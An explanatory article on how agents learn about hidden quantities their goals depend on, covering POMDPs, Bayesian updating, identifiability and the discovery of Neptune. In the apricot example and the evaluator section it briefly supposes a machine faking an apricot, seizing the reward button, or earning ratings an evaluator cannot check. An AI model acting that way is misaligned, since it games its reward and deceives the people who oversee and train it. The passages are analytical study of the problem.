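# Learning about goal-relevant quantities that an agent never observes directly

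## Observations, hidden variables and goals

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program. An agent rarely observes everything that matters to it. A physician who wants a patient to live longer relies on blood tests and scans, and a central bank that wants to keep an economy from overheating relies on price indices and employment surveys. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory of learning by trial and error, gives two software examples. A medical support system observes lab results and symptoms but not the disease behind them, and a dialogue program observes the user's words but not the user's satisfaction.

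Statisticians, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all studied this problem, mostly in different words, so a few terms need defining. An *observation* is anything the agent receives as data, such as a sensor reading, a test result or a rating. A *hidden variable* is a quantity in the world, or in a model of it, that the agent never receives as data; statisticians call it a latent variable. The *outcome variable* is the quantity that a goal is about. It can be observable, as checkmate is to a chess player. When it is hidden or slow to appear, people often use a *proxy*, an observed quantity that stands in for it, such as exam marks for what pupils have learned.

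Taken strictly, these definitions count more things as hidden than everyday speech does. The reading on a wind gauge is an observation, while the wind itself is a hidden variable that normally causes the reading. The distinction matters when the gauge fails. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a gauge that has jammed at "no wind" and keeps producing readings that no longer depend on the wind.

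### How an agent keeps track of what it cannot see

The standard mathematical description of such an agent, the partially observable Markov decision process, came into AI from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. In each round, the world is in some state *s* that the agent does not see, and the agent takes an action *a*. The world moves to a new state *s′* with probability T(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the agent receives an observation *o* with probability O(*s′*, *a*, *o*). A payoff function R(*s*, *a*) gives the value of taking that action in that state.

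Kaelbling and colleagues' running example is a robot in a large office building where many places look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess, it would have no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall, so the researchers have it keep a probability for every possible state. They point out that if these probabilities are computed properly, the full record of the robot's actions and observations would add no information about where it is now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent has observed, and the robot can apply it to these probabilities.

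To compute the list, the robot needs a *world model*, an internal account of how states of the world produce observations and respond to actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the term in roughly this sense. Other definitions emphasize prediction. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how the changes depend on the agent's actions. The model's hidden state summarizes the past well enough to forecast future observations, payoffs and other task-relevant signals.

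The difference in emphasis matters for hidden outcomes because a summary can forecast the next camera frame very well and still leave out something the goal depends on. The Shanghai team similarly argue that video generators may produce very realistic footage without preserving the hidden state a planner would need.

### Prior, posterior and updating

An agent's *prior* is its set of probabilities before it takes some data into account, and its *posterior* is the set afterwards. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the step from one to the other with a small problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each arrangement. It can listen before opening a door. Listening indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time and the other door 15% of the time.

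Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Either the tiger is on the left and the sound was accurate, which had probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, or the tiger is on the right and the sound was misleading, which had probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The posterior for "left" is the accurate case's share of the total, 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. If the agent listens again and hears "left" again, the same calculation with 0.85 as the prior gives about 0.97. If it had heard "right" the second time, the probability of "left" would have returned to 0.5.

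The reward is worth 10, meeting the tiger −100 and listening −1. If the probability that the reward is behind the right-hand door is 0.85, opening that door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so it is better to listen again. At 0.97, opening it is worth about 6.7. When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by two. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

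These calculations are correct only if the agent has the right figure for the accuracy of its hearing. Kaelbling and colleagues give it that figure, along with the rest of a correct model. An agent that assumed 85% when the truth was 50% would still arrive at 0.97, but it would open the tiger's door half the time. It would soon discover the error here, because it sees what is behind the door it opens, but an agent whose outcome variable stays hidden has no such check.

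### Goals over observations and goals over states

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) writes an agent's history of actions and observations as *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). A goal over observations, such as getting the highest number on a score display, can be scored from the observations in *h* alone. A goal over states concerns how the world is, whether or not the agent has observed it.

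Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a machine that is meant to put one apricot on a plate. The machine receives a video feed of the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate. "Get the button pressed" is a goal over observations, and "have an apricot on the plate" is a goal over states. The two goals call for the same behaviour as long as the person presses the button for real apricots and nothing else. Making a convincing fake apricot or taking control of the button achieves only the first goal.

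People often have goals over states of the world, including states they cannot observe. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness even though he can neither see nor hear them. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values are about, gives the example of someone who wants a person who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, and who may never find out. Tricking the wisher into believing that all is well would not fulfil the wish, because it is about the missing person.

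How can an agent pursue something that it cannot see? Hibbard's proposal is that it should use the probabilities in its world model:

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · u_q(*h*, *z*), summed over *z*

Here *q* is the model that best explains the history so far, *z* is one possible run of hidden states, and u_q is how good things would be if *z* were the true run. For a single yes-or-no variable, the sum has two terms. If Hibbard assigns probability 0.9 to his dogs being well, and utility 1 to their being well and 0 to their being ill, his current estimate of utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

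The result is again a number calculated from the history, but here the agent can calculate it correctly and still fail to reach its goal. An agent that wants a high number on a display can read the display and know how it has done, whereas Hibbard can reason without error, arrive at 0.9, and still have a sick dog. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents that do not perceive their own payoffs, makes the point formally. Replacing the true payoff with the agent's own expectation of it leaves the expected total of every policy unchanged. But it spoils the comparison with an agent that knew the truth from the start, which would show how much the agent loses by being wrong about the payoff.

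### Three ways for an outcome to go unobserved

Some outcomes are hidden only temporarily, or only until someone spends resources to observe them. Whether a patient lives another ten years is known after ten years. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies learning when rewards are only sometimes visible. In it, an agent can push a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see its rewards but gives it a penalty for as long as monitoring stays on.

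Observing something can also damage it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a closed box in which levers control a machine that can bend scrap metal into paperclips. Opening a shutter reveals the metal but also makes the machine move chaotically, which ruins whatever shape the metal had. An agent that wants paperclips can open the shutter occasionally to test its technique, but it must leave the shutter closed for the paperclips it wants to keep.

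Other outcomes are never observed directly but affect the data that an agent does observe. Friedl and colleagues describe a program that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't include sunshine, but sunshine affects the quantities they do include, so the program can estimate it. Similarly, astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, one degree from the calculated position.

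Inference from traces can be very good, but only to the extent that different values of the hidden variable would leave different traces. Statisticians call a variable *identifiable* when the full probability distribution of the observations, given the model's assumptions, determines its value.

Finally, a variable may make no difference to anything the agent could observe, whatever the agent did. The classic example comes from Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Two such hypotheses are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they give every possible observation the same probability.

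Updating cannot separate possibilities that predict the same observations. In the tiger problem, an agent that knew its hearing was right only 50% of the time would multiply both of its probabilities by 0.5 after every report, so its posterior would stay at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the general principle that new evidence that fits two possibilities equally well leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. If the agent's prior made one of them twice as likely as the other, its posterior will do the same, however much of this evidence it receives.

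Few people's goals depend on the absolute velocity of the universe, so it rarely matters that no one can observe it. An unobservable variable becomes a problem when a payoff depends on it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a very small example with two states that carry different payoffs but look the same under every experiment. The agent has two hypotheses about how its actions lead to these states. The best action under one hypothesis is the wrong action under the other, and no experiment can favour either. The essay distinguishes this from caring about things that are merely far away. Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and will probably never see the result. But the people she wants to help exist, and others can measure how they are doing. Her position would be very different if she cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose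 condition made no difference to how the world behaved.

### Hidden from whom

Alice's case already involves two observers, Alice and whoever measures health where the money goes. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker case. An agent can go right, up or left. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, and the agent can never observe the result of going left. What lies on the left therefore makes no difference to any of this agent's observations, though a bystander on that side could see it.

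Friedl and colleagues build this relativity into their definition. For a given decision, the observable variables are those the agent can immediately access when it decides, and all others are latent. "Hidden" is therefore short for "hidden from this observer at this time". When Galle first saw Neptune through his telescope, for example, it was no longer hidden from him but was still hidden from everyone else.

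When developers train an AI, at least two observers matter: the AI and its *evaluator*, the person or system whose judgements the developers use to train it. The AI may have data that the evaluator lacks, and it may also infer more from the same data. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its camera images and laser range measurements to a human operator. Both receive the same data, and neither can directly observe the actual shapes and distances of the objects around the drone. But the operator cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone's estimates of those shapes and distances may be much better.

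The reverse also happens. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, a human supervisor hands out the rewards for a task and then leaves. The agent now receives no reward signal, although the task is the same and the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards. The supervisor could say how good each action is, but the agent has to rely on memory and inference.

Friedl and colleagues note that developers cannot base their feedback directly on variables that are hidden from them. Better instruments help, but the authors doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable. For the AI, a rating is one more observation, and it depends on what the rater saw. For example, a machine standing next to a wax apricot may have good evidence that it is wax, while a person across the room takes it for a real one and gives a good rating.

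Suppose an agent has a goal over states and a mistaken estimate of the outcome variable, and it updates correctly on each new observation. When will the data move the estimate towards the truth, and when can the estimate stay wrong indefinitely even though the agent forecasts each observation well?

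## Why experience corrects predictions of observations but not every estimate of a hidden variable

An agent can check a forecast of an observation directly against data, but it can check an estimate of a hidden variable only through the forecasts that the estimate implies. The argument that this makes a lasting difference has three premises.

1. A forecast of an observation gets a score when the observation arrives. If the day turns out dry, every hypothesis that made rain very likely loses probability to those that did not.
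2. The value of a hidden variable never arrives. A hypothesis about it can gain or lose probability only through the observations that it makes more or less likely.
3. Updating, as in the tiger problem, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. Observationally equivalent hypotheses therefore always get the same multiplier.

For two hypotheses *h*₁ and *h*₂ and data *D*, the rule is:

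P(*h*₁ | *D*) / P(*h*₂ | *D*) = [P(*h*₁) / P(*h*₂)] × [P(*D* | *h*₁) / P(*D* | *h*₂)]

If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the last bracket equals 1 whatever the data, leaving only the prior ratio.

### A test that comes back positive in 30% of people

Suppose a town tests a large random sample of its residents for a disease, and 30% of the results are positive. That rate depends on three numbers that nobody in the town observes. They are the prevalence (the share of people who are ill), the sensitivity of the test (the share of ill people who test positive) and its specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative):

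P(positive) = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Very different combinations give the same 30%.

| Hypothesis | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results | Positives who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Fallible test | 25% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| False alarms only | 0% | any | 70% | 30% | 0% |

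With the fallible test, ill people who test positive make up 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of everyone tested, and healthy people who test positive make up 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Positive results total 0.30, and 0.225 / 0.30 = 75% of them come from ill people. Under all three hypotheses, the next result and every later one have a 30% chance of being positive.

On a fourth hypothesis, "rare disease", 10% of people are ill and the test is perfect. A trusting physician starts with probabilities of 40% for "perfect test", 20% for "fallible test", 10% for "false alarms only" and 30% for "rare disease". A suspicious colleague starts with 10% for "perfect test" and 40% for "false alarms only", and agrees on the other two. They see 100 results, 30 of them positive. This record is about 4.7 million times more probable on any of the three hypotheses in the table than on "rare disease", so both physicians drop "rare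 disease". Because the record is equally probable on the other three, it doesn't change how likely the physicians think each of those is relative to the others.

The other three hypotheses keep their proportions. The trusting physician now gives them 57%, 29% and 14%, and expects about 79% of the people who tested positive to be ill. The suspicious physician gives them 14%, 29% and 57%, and expects about 36%. If treating a healthy person does as much harm as treating an ill person does good, the trusting physician should treat everyone who tests positive and the suspicious one should treat nobody. They make the same forecast for the next result, and another million results from the same test would not reduce their disagreement about whom to treat. A different kind of test might reduce it, as might seeing how treated patients fare.

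### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people who start with different priors will, under a fairly mild condition, come to agree about the future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, sets it out as follows. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for infinite sequences of observations *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on. After both have seen the first *n* observations, let *d*ₙ be their largest disagreement about any event *A* in the future of the sequence:

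*d*ₙ = sup | P(*A* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − Q(*A* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) |, taken over all such events *A*

The condition is that Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that the agent with prior P gives positive probability to every event that the agent with prior Q does. Then *d*ₙ goes to zero with Q-probability 1. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, each agent is certain that their forecasts will merge.

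QuantEcon illustrates merging with two people who watch the same coin. At the start, one gives heads a probability of about 0.11 and the other about 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. But *d*ₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers events in the distant future, such as the long-run share of heads being below some value near 0.64.

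The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers sequences that one of the agents would have expected, for example when someone draws the coin's bias at random from that agent's own prior. It does not apply to this coin, because each agent has spread their prior smoothly over every possible bias and so gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon instead uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to explain why the two agents still converge.

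Why does the theorem cover future observations only? The proof follows the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the observations so far. This ratio settles down to a limit as observations accumulate. In the theorem's setting every event concerns the observations, so the full infinite record would settle every question, and the limit captures the whole difference between Q and P. Now add a hidden variable *h*. The whole difference becomes a product of two factors:

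[Q(*x*) / P(*x*)] × [Q(*h* | *x*) / P(*h* | *x*)], where *x* is the full infinite record

Observations determine the left-hand factor. The right-hand factor compares what the two agents would believe about *h* after seeing all the observations, and the theorem does not limit it. The two physicians already agree completely about future test results, so their *d*ₙ is zero, but one still assigns four times as much probability as the other to nobody being ill.

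Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, build on the same gap. In their main example the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch a long series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. If both people know how often each state produces *a*, the long-run frequency reveals the state. If they are unsure, each ends up with the following odds, where *r* is the long-run frequency of *a*, and *f*_A and *f*_B are the probability densities that the person gave to this frequency beforehand in each state:

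final odds of A to B = prior odds × *f*_A(*r*) / *f*_B(*r*)

More signals cannot change anything on the right-hand side once the two people know *r*. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the signals can cause large and permanent disagreement, depending on the shape of the uncertainty. In their canonical example, disagreement persists if the probabilities of surprising frequencies fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and vanishes if they fall off as fast as in a normal distribution. The two people's opinions can also come close together for a long time before moving apart again.

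One of their examples shows why such beliefs might be reasonable. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country would take it as strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but if they found it everywhere they looked, they would start to doubt their detectors.

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys noticed something similar in 1938. He wrote that if people have applied a law to a large body of data without finding a systematic discrepancy, the probability of a further inference from the law "approaches certainty whether the law ..." (quoted in Vovk, 2023, *Convergence of opinions*).

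### What happens to the rest of the prior

The physicians had only a few hypotheses each, but the same result holds for continuous quantities. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, splits the unknowns in a model into φ, which fixes the distribution of the data, and λ, which makes no difference to the data once φ is given. In the disease example φ is the rate of positive results, and λ could be the false-positive rate. Because P(*D* | φ, λ) = P(*D* | φ), Bayes' rule gives:

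P(λ | φ, *D*) = P(*D* | φ, λ) × P(λ | φ) / P(*D* | φ) = P(λ | φ)

So no dataset changes what the agent believes about λ given φ. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses this property to define non-identifiability, and criticizes many data analysts for overlooking it and reporting interval estimates for non-identifiable parameters.

Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. If none of the 36 people with missing results had HIV, 6.6% of the sample (52 / 787) had it. If all of them did, the figure was 11.2% (88 / 787). Gustafson starts with a uniform prior for the share of missing results that would have been positive, and the posterior for that share is also uniform, whatever the survey finds. A survey a thousand times larger would measure the proportions of negative, positive and missing results almost exactly,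 but it would not narrow that posterior. An analyst can get a single figure of about 6.9% by assuming that people with missing results have HIV as often as everyone else, but the survey cannot test that assumption.

*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains that data can change an agent's overall opinion about λ because the prior may link λ to φ. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 20% chance that a batch of test kits is contaminated. She expects a positive rate of either 10% or 30%, and gives the higher rate a probability of 0.9 if the batch is contaminated and 0.2 if it is clean. As results come in and she learns that the rate is 30%, her probability of contamination rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53%. It then stays at 53% however many more results she sees. How much she learned about contamination depended entirely on how her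 prior linked it to the positive rate, and these results cannot test that link.

Gustafson's survey contains a more misleading case. He gives equal prior probability to two models, one that assumes the people with missing results are like the rest and one that leaves this open. After the survey, the first model has a probability of 79%, though its assumption can't be tested. The calculation uses no information about the missing people's health, so the increase is not evidence that they are like the rest. The first model gained probability because it better predicted how many results would be missing. It treated every missing fraction as equally likely, while the open model's prior made a small fraction unlikely, and only 4.6% of the results were missing.

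Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums up the position as "no Bayesian free lunch". An agent with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, can always calculate a posterior, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. The choice of prior ordinarily matters less as data accumulate. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a paper on robust statistics, points out that its effect does not disappear in nonidentified models, and therefore recommends checking how conclusions change across a range of priors.

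### The same argument in machine learning

Most machine-learning systems have no explicit prior. Developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the system's predictions are from the data. A training procedure then changes the system's parameters θ step by step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If *f*_θ(*x*) is the prediction on input *x* and *y* is the correct value, the loss on one example is ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*). The training loss is the average of this quantity over the training examples.

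Suppose the parameters move a small distance *t* in a direction that leaves every prediction on the training examples unchanged. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = average of (∂ℓ/∂*f*) × (d*f*/d*t*) = 0

because d*f*/d*t* is zero for every example. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and the training data exert no pull along it.

Suppose a model of the disease test has prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as its parameters, currently set at 25%, 90% and 90%. If specificity falls to 80% and prevalence to about 14.3%, the model still predicts that 30% of tests will be positive, and its loss is unchanged. But its estimate of the share of positives who are ill drops from 75% to 43%. Which of these equally well-fitting settings training reaches depends on other factors, such as the starting values, any penalty on large parameters and the design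 of the model. Researchers call the resulting preference for some settings over others *inductive bias*, and here it acts as a prior.

An experiment with simulated planets shows a related failure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that learned to predict planets' movements very accurately. When researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), reports that forces failed to emerge inside the model even with 20 billion tokens (small units of data) to learn from. The study proposes an explanation based on inductive bias, a model's built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others.

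In the planet example, unlike the disease test, the observations contained the answer, because anyone who knows a planet's mass and full path can calculate the force on it. The model still learned to predict positions well without learning the force. A trained system's estimate of a hidden variable can therefore stay wrong even when the data could in principle have corrected it, so the practical problem is larger than the theorem about equivalent hypotheses suggests.

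### Forecasts that experience leaves wrong

Some forecasts of observations have the same problem. If one commentator gives a referendum a 60% chance of passing and another gives it 80%, and it passes, the odds between their views shift toward the second by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. The referendum happens once, so no more evidence of this kind will come. Statisticians can pool many one-off forecasts by the same commentator, but only by assuming that the forecasts are alike in some relevant way. The convergence theorems don't help with short records either. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and Vovk's own version describe only what happens in the limit, which Vovk regards as a big disadvantage.

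Forecasts about actions that nobody takes are never tested. A physician who wrongly believes that a drug harms her patients will not prescribe it, so she will never see the recoveries that would change her mind. Meanwhile, all her forecasts about the treatments she does use may be correct. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies problems of this general kind. In each period the agent acts, sees a consequence and updates a model that may be wrong from the start, so its beliefs affect the data it will get. The theory of regret deals with how much an agent loses through such mistakes. The physician's error differs from the disagreement over the disease test in that she could prescribe the drug and find out.

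Finally, an agent may have given the truth a probability of zero. Someone who is certain that 10% of people are ill and that the test is perfect will go on forecasting 10% while 30% of results come back positive. QuantEcon shows that *d*ₙ can stay at its maximum of 1 forever when two agents are certain of different rates. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how such agents attribute any discrepancy to chance, however large the sample and however unlikely the coincidence. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite the statistician David Freedman's result that, when there are infinitely many possible signals, a person can give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one and still make forecasts that diverge dramatically from those of someone who knows it.

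An outside observer can at least detect this last kind of error. Vovk's version of the theorem replaces the condition on priors with a sceptic who bets against two forecasters at the odds they announce. He proved that the sceptic has a strategy under which either the two forecasts converge or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. For instance, a sceptic betting against the person who insists on 10% could triple her money on each positive result and keep seven-ninths of it on each negative one. These bets are fair at 10%, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. After 100 results with 30 positives, she would have turned $1 into about $4.7 million.

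No such strategy exists for the disagreement between the two physicians. Even a bettor who knew that nobody in the town was ill could not use that knowledge to win money on test results, because both physicians already quote the correct odds. Forecasters can also be wrong forever, but if they are persistently wrong about a repeated observation, anyone can use their record to show it.

### How Uranus gave Neptune away

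The opposite objection is that people often correct their beliefs about hidden things. Neptune is the best-known example, and the details of that case show what made correction possible.

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found 17 older sightings in which observers had mistaken it for a star. No orbit fitted both the old and the new positions. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the hidden causes astronomers proposed, each of which had consequences they could check. Errors in the old observations could not explain why the new ones soon strayed from the predictions too. A collision with a comet would have changed the orbit once, but the deviations kept changing. Neither a resisting medium nor a massive moon could account for the positions, which spanned more than a century. The remaining explanations were a failure of Newton's law of gravity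 at great distances or an unseen planet.

Urbain Le Verrier, who never doubted Newton's law of gravitation, calculated where Neptune should be and wrote to Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. They found one that was not on the chart, and by the next night it had moved.

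Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position to within a degree, but his estimates of its distance and mass were much less accurate, because the motion of Uranus did not determine them as well. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compares his planet with the real one. He put it at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and gave it 36 times the Earth's mass, while Neptune is at about 30 times the distance and has 17 times the mass. Uranus responded mainly to the strength of the planet's pull, which grows with mass and shrinks with the square of distance, so a heavy planet far away can have much the same effect as a lighter one closer in. His value for mass divided by distance squared was about 1.5 times too large, a smaller error than the factor of 2.1 in the mass. He took his starting value for the distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern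 in the spacing of the known planets, so it was in effect a prior.

The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce cited this mismatch when he told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet of Le Verrier's theory and that Galle had found it by "a happy accident" (Kent, *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*, 2011). Yet Peirce also held that the real Neptune could account for the motion of Uranus, given a more plausible distance. If so, two quite different planets could explain roughly the same data. Le Verrier replied in 1848 that he had placed Neptune a little too far away but had made it a little too big (reproduced in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, 2017). By then astronomers also had evidence from Neptune's moon Triton, which William Lassell had found on 10 October 1846. Its motion gave Neptune a much lower mass than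 Le Verrier's estimate.

The same method has a poor record elsewhere. Batygin and colleagues call Neptune the only planet in the solar system discovered from its effects on other orbits. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit to explain why that orbit turns slightly faster than it should. A planet of about three Earth masses would have accounted for the extra turning, but general relativity accounts for it without one. The search for a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses led to Pluto in 1930, close to the expected position. Pluto turned out to be about 3,200 times too light, and the irregularities that had prompted the search disappeared when astronomers revised Neptune's mass by 0.5%.

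Batygin and colleagues argue that the clustered orbits of distant icy bodies are evidence for another planet, Planet Nine. Cooper (2026) reports in *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet* that no one had found it as of 30 November 2026.

In each of these cases, more than one hidden cause could have produced the observed effect. People made progress when the rival causes would lead to different observations elsewhere, such as in a patch of sky or in the motion of a moon. The discovery of Neptune therefore counts against the claim that experience never corrects beliefs about hidden things. It does not affect the argument about observationally equivalent hypotheses, because someone with a telescope can tell a planet from an empty patch of sky.

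### The exact form of the asymmetry

Florens and Simoni's definition of an identified quantity gives a version of the asymmetry that withstands both objections. If P^θ is the distribution of observations under hypothesis θ, a quantity *a*(θ) is identified when P^θ₁ = P^θ₂ always implies *a*(θ₁) = *a*(θ₂). The probability that the next test is positive is part of P^θ, so it is always identified. A hidden variable may not be. The share of positives who are ill is not identified when one test is the only source of data, whereas Neptune's position in the sky was close to identified, given Newton's laws and enough sightings of Uranus.

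If an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of observation, a wrong forecast of it will eventually conflict with the data, and updating will correct the forecast as long as the prior gave the truth enough probability. But a wrong estimate of a hidden variable may not conflict with any observation, because different values of the variable can predict exactly the same observations. When they do, the agent's probabilities for those values keep their prior ratios however much data it collects, even if it updates perfectly and all its forecasts are right.

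P^θ is the distribution of the observations that the agent's own actions and instruments produce. Until someone tries an action, forecasts about its results can therefore stay wrong, just as estimates of a hidden variable can. Similarly, a new instrument can make it easy to answer a question that earlier observations could not settle. For example, twenty accurate biopsies of people who tested positive would almost certainly show whether all, three-quarters or none of the positives in the town are ill.

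## When observations determine a hidden variable

If everyone in a town takes one medical test of unknown accuracy, the results can't determine how many people are ill, however large the town is. If everyone takes three suitable tests, the results can determine both that number and each test's accuracy, even though nobody learns for certain who is ill. The calculation relies on assumptions, some of them hard to check, about how illness affects the results.

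### Definition and symmetries

As before, θ stands for a model's unknowns and P^θ for the distribution of observations that a particular setting of them produces. To study identifiability, statisticians pretend that they know this distribution exactly, as if from unlimited data, and ask what it reveals about θ. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call a model *strictly identifiable* if different settings always produce different distributions:

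θ ≠ θ′ implies P^θ ≠ P^θ′

The single test from the previous section does not meet this definition, because many settings of its three unknowns give the same rate of positive results. According to Florens and Simoni, unlimited data in such a case can still identify the group of observationally equivalent settings that contains the true one, but not which setting in that group is true.

In many models the members of a group differ only by a symmetry, a change to the hidden variables that leaves the distribution of the observations unchanged. The simplest symmetry is a swap of labels. A model that divides people into class 1 and class 2 makes the same predictions if the two classes swap names and each keeps its probabilities. With *r* classes there are *r*! equivalent labellings. Allman and colleagues regard identifiability up to relabelling as largely enough for practical use. A physician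 needs to know which class is the ill one, but she can work that out from a single extra fact, such as that ill people test positive more often than healthy people.

Other symmetries do more damage. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain the correlations between pupils' exam marks by a few hidden abilities. Suppose each mark equals *a*·*v* + *b*·*m* plus noise, where *v* is verbal ability, *m* is mathematical ability, and the two are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now define two other variables:

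*g* = (*v* + *m*)/√2 and *d* = (*v* − *m*)/√2

*g* and *d* are also independent and normal with variance 1, and the same mark equals [(*a* + *b*)/√2]·*g* + [(*a* − *b*)/√2]·*d* plus noise. "Verbal and mathematical ability" and "general ability and a leaning towards words" therefore fit the marks equally well. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees, and every other angle gives another equivalent pair. Any of these pairs can be used to forecast marks, but a school that wants to improve mathematical ability needs the right one, which it cannot determine from the marks. Some quantities are the same for every pair, such as the two abilities' combined contribution to the variance of a mark, *a*² + *b*².

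### When the data fix only a range

Between a single value and no information at all lies *partial identification*. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a question and half of them say yes. The true share of people who would say yes is:

(yes among those who answer × 0.8) + (yes among those who don't × 0.2)

The first term is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The survey contains no information about the second term, which could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the true share lies between 40% and 60%. This range is the *identified set*, the set of all values compatible with the distribution of the observations. Its width equals the share of people who don't answer, and a larger sample does not shrink it. Gustafson's range of 6.6% to 11.2% for the HIV survey comes from the same reasoning.

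Charles Manski introduced these bounds in 1989. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply them to a summer 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll. The pollsters called more than 113,000 registered voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Of those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 percentage points. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's true support could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

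Nobody believes the range was that wide, and pollsters have some evidence for a narrower one, because elections eventually show how people voted. Suppose a pollster could justify the assumption that support among non-respondents was within five points of support among respondents. The identified set would then run from about 49.5% to 59.3%, so even this fairly strong assumption would not settle which candidate was ahead.

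The example shows why *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) does not treat identification as a yes-or-no matter. Weak assumptions give wide ranges that most people can accept, and stronger ones give narrower ranges that more people will dispute. Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. A range of 40% to 60% is enough to tell whether at least a third of people would say yes, but not whether a majority would.

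Many researchers pick one value from the identified set, often by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He quotes Sterkenburg's (2025) defence of simplicity, which draws on statistical learning theory and does not rely on that belief. But that theory mainly concerns errors in predicting observations, and all the values in an identified set predict the observations equally well.

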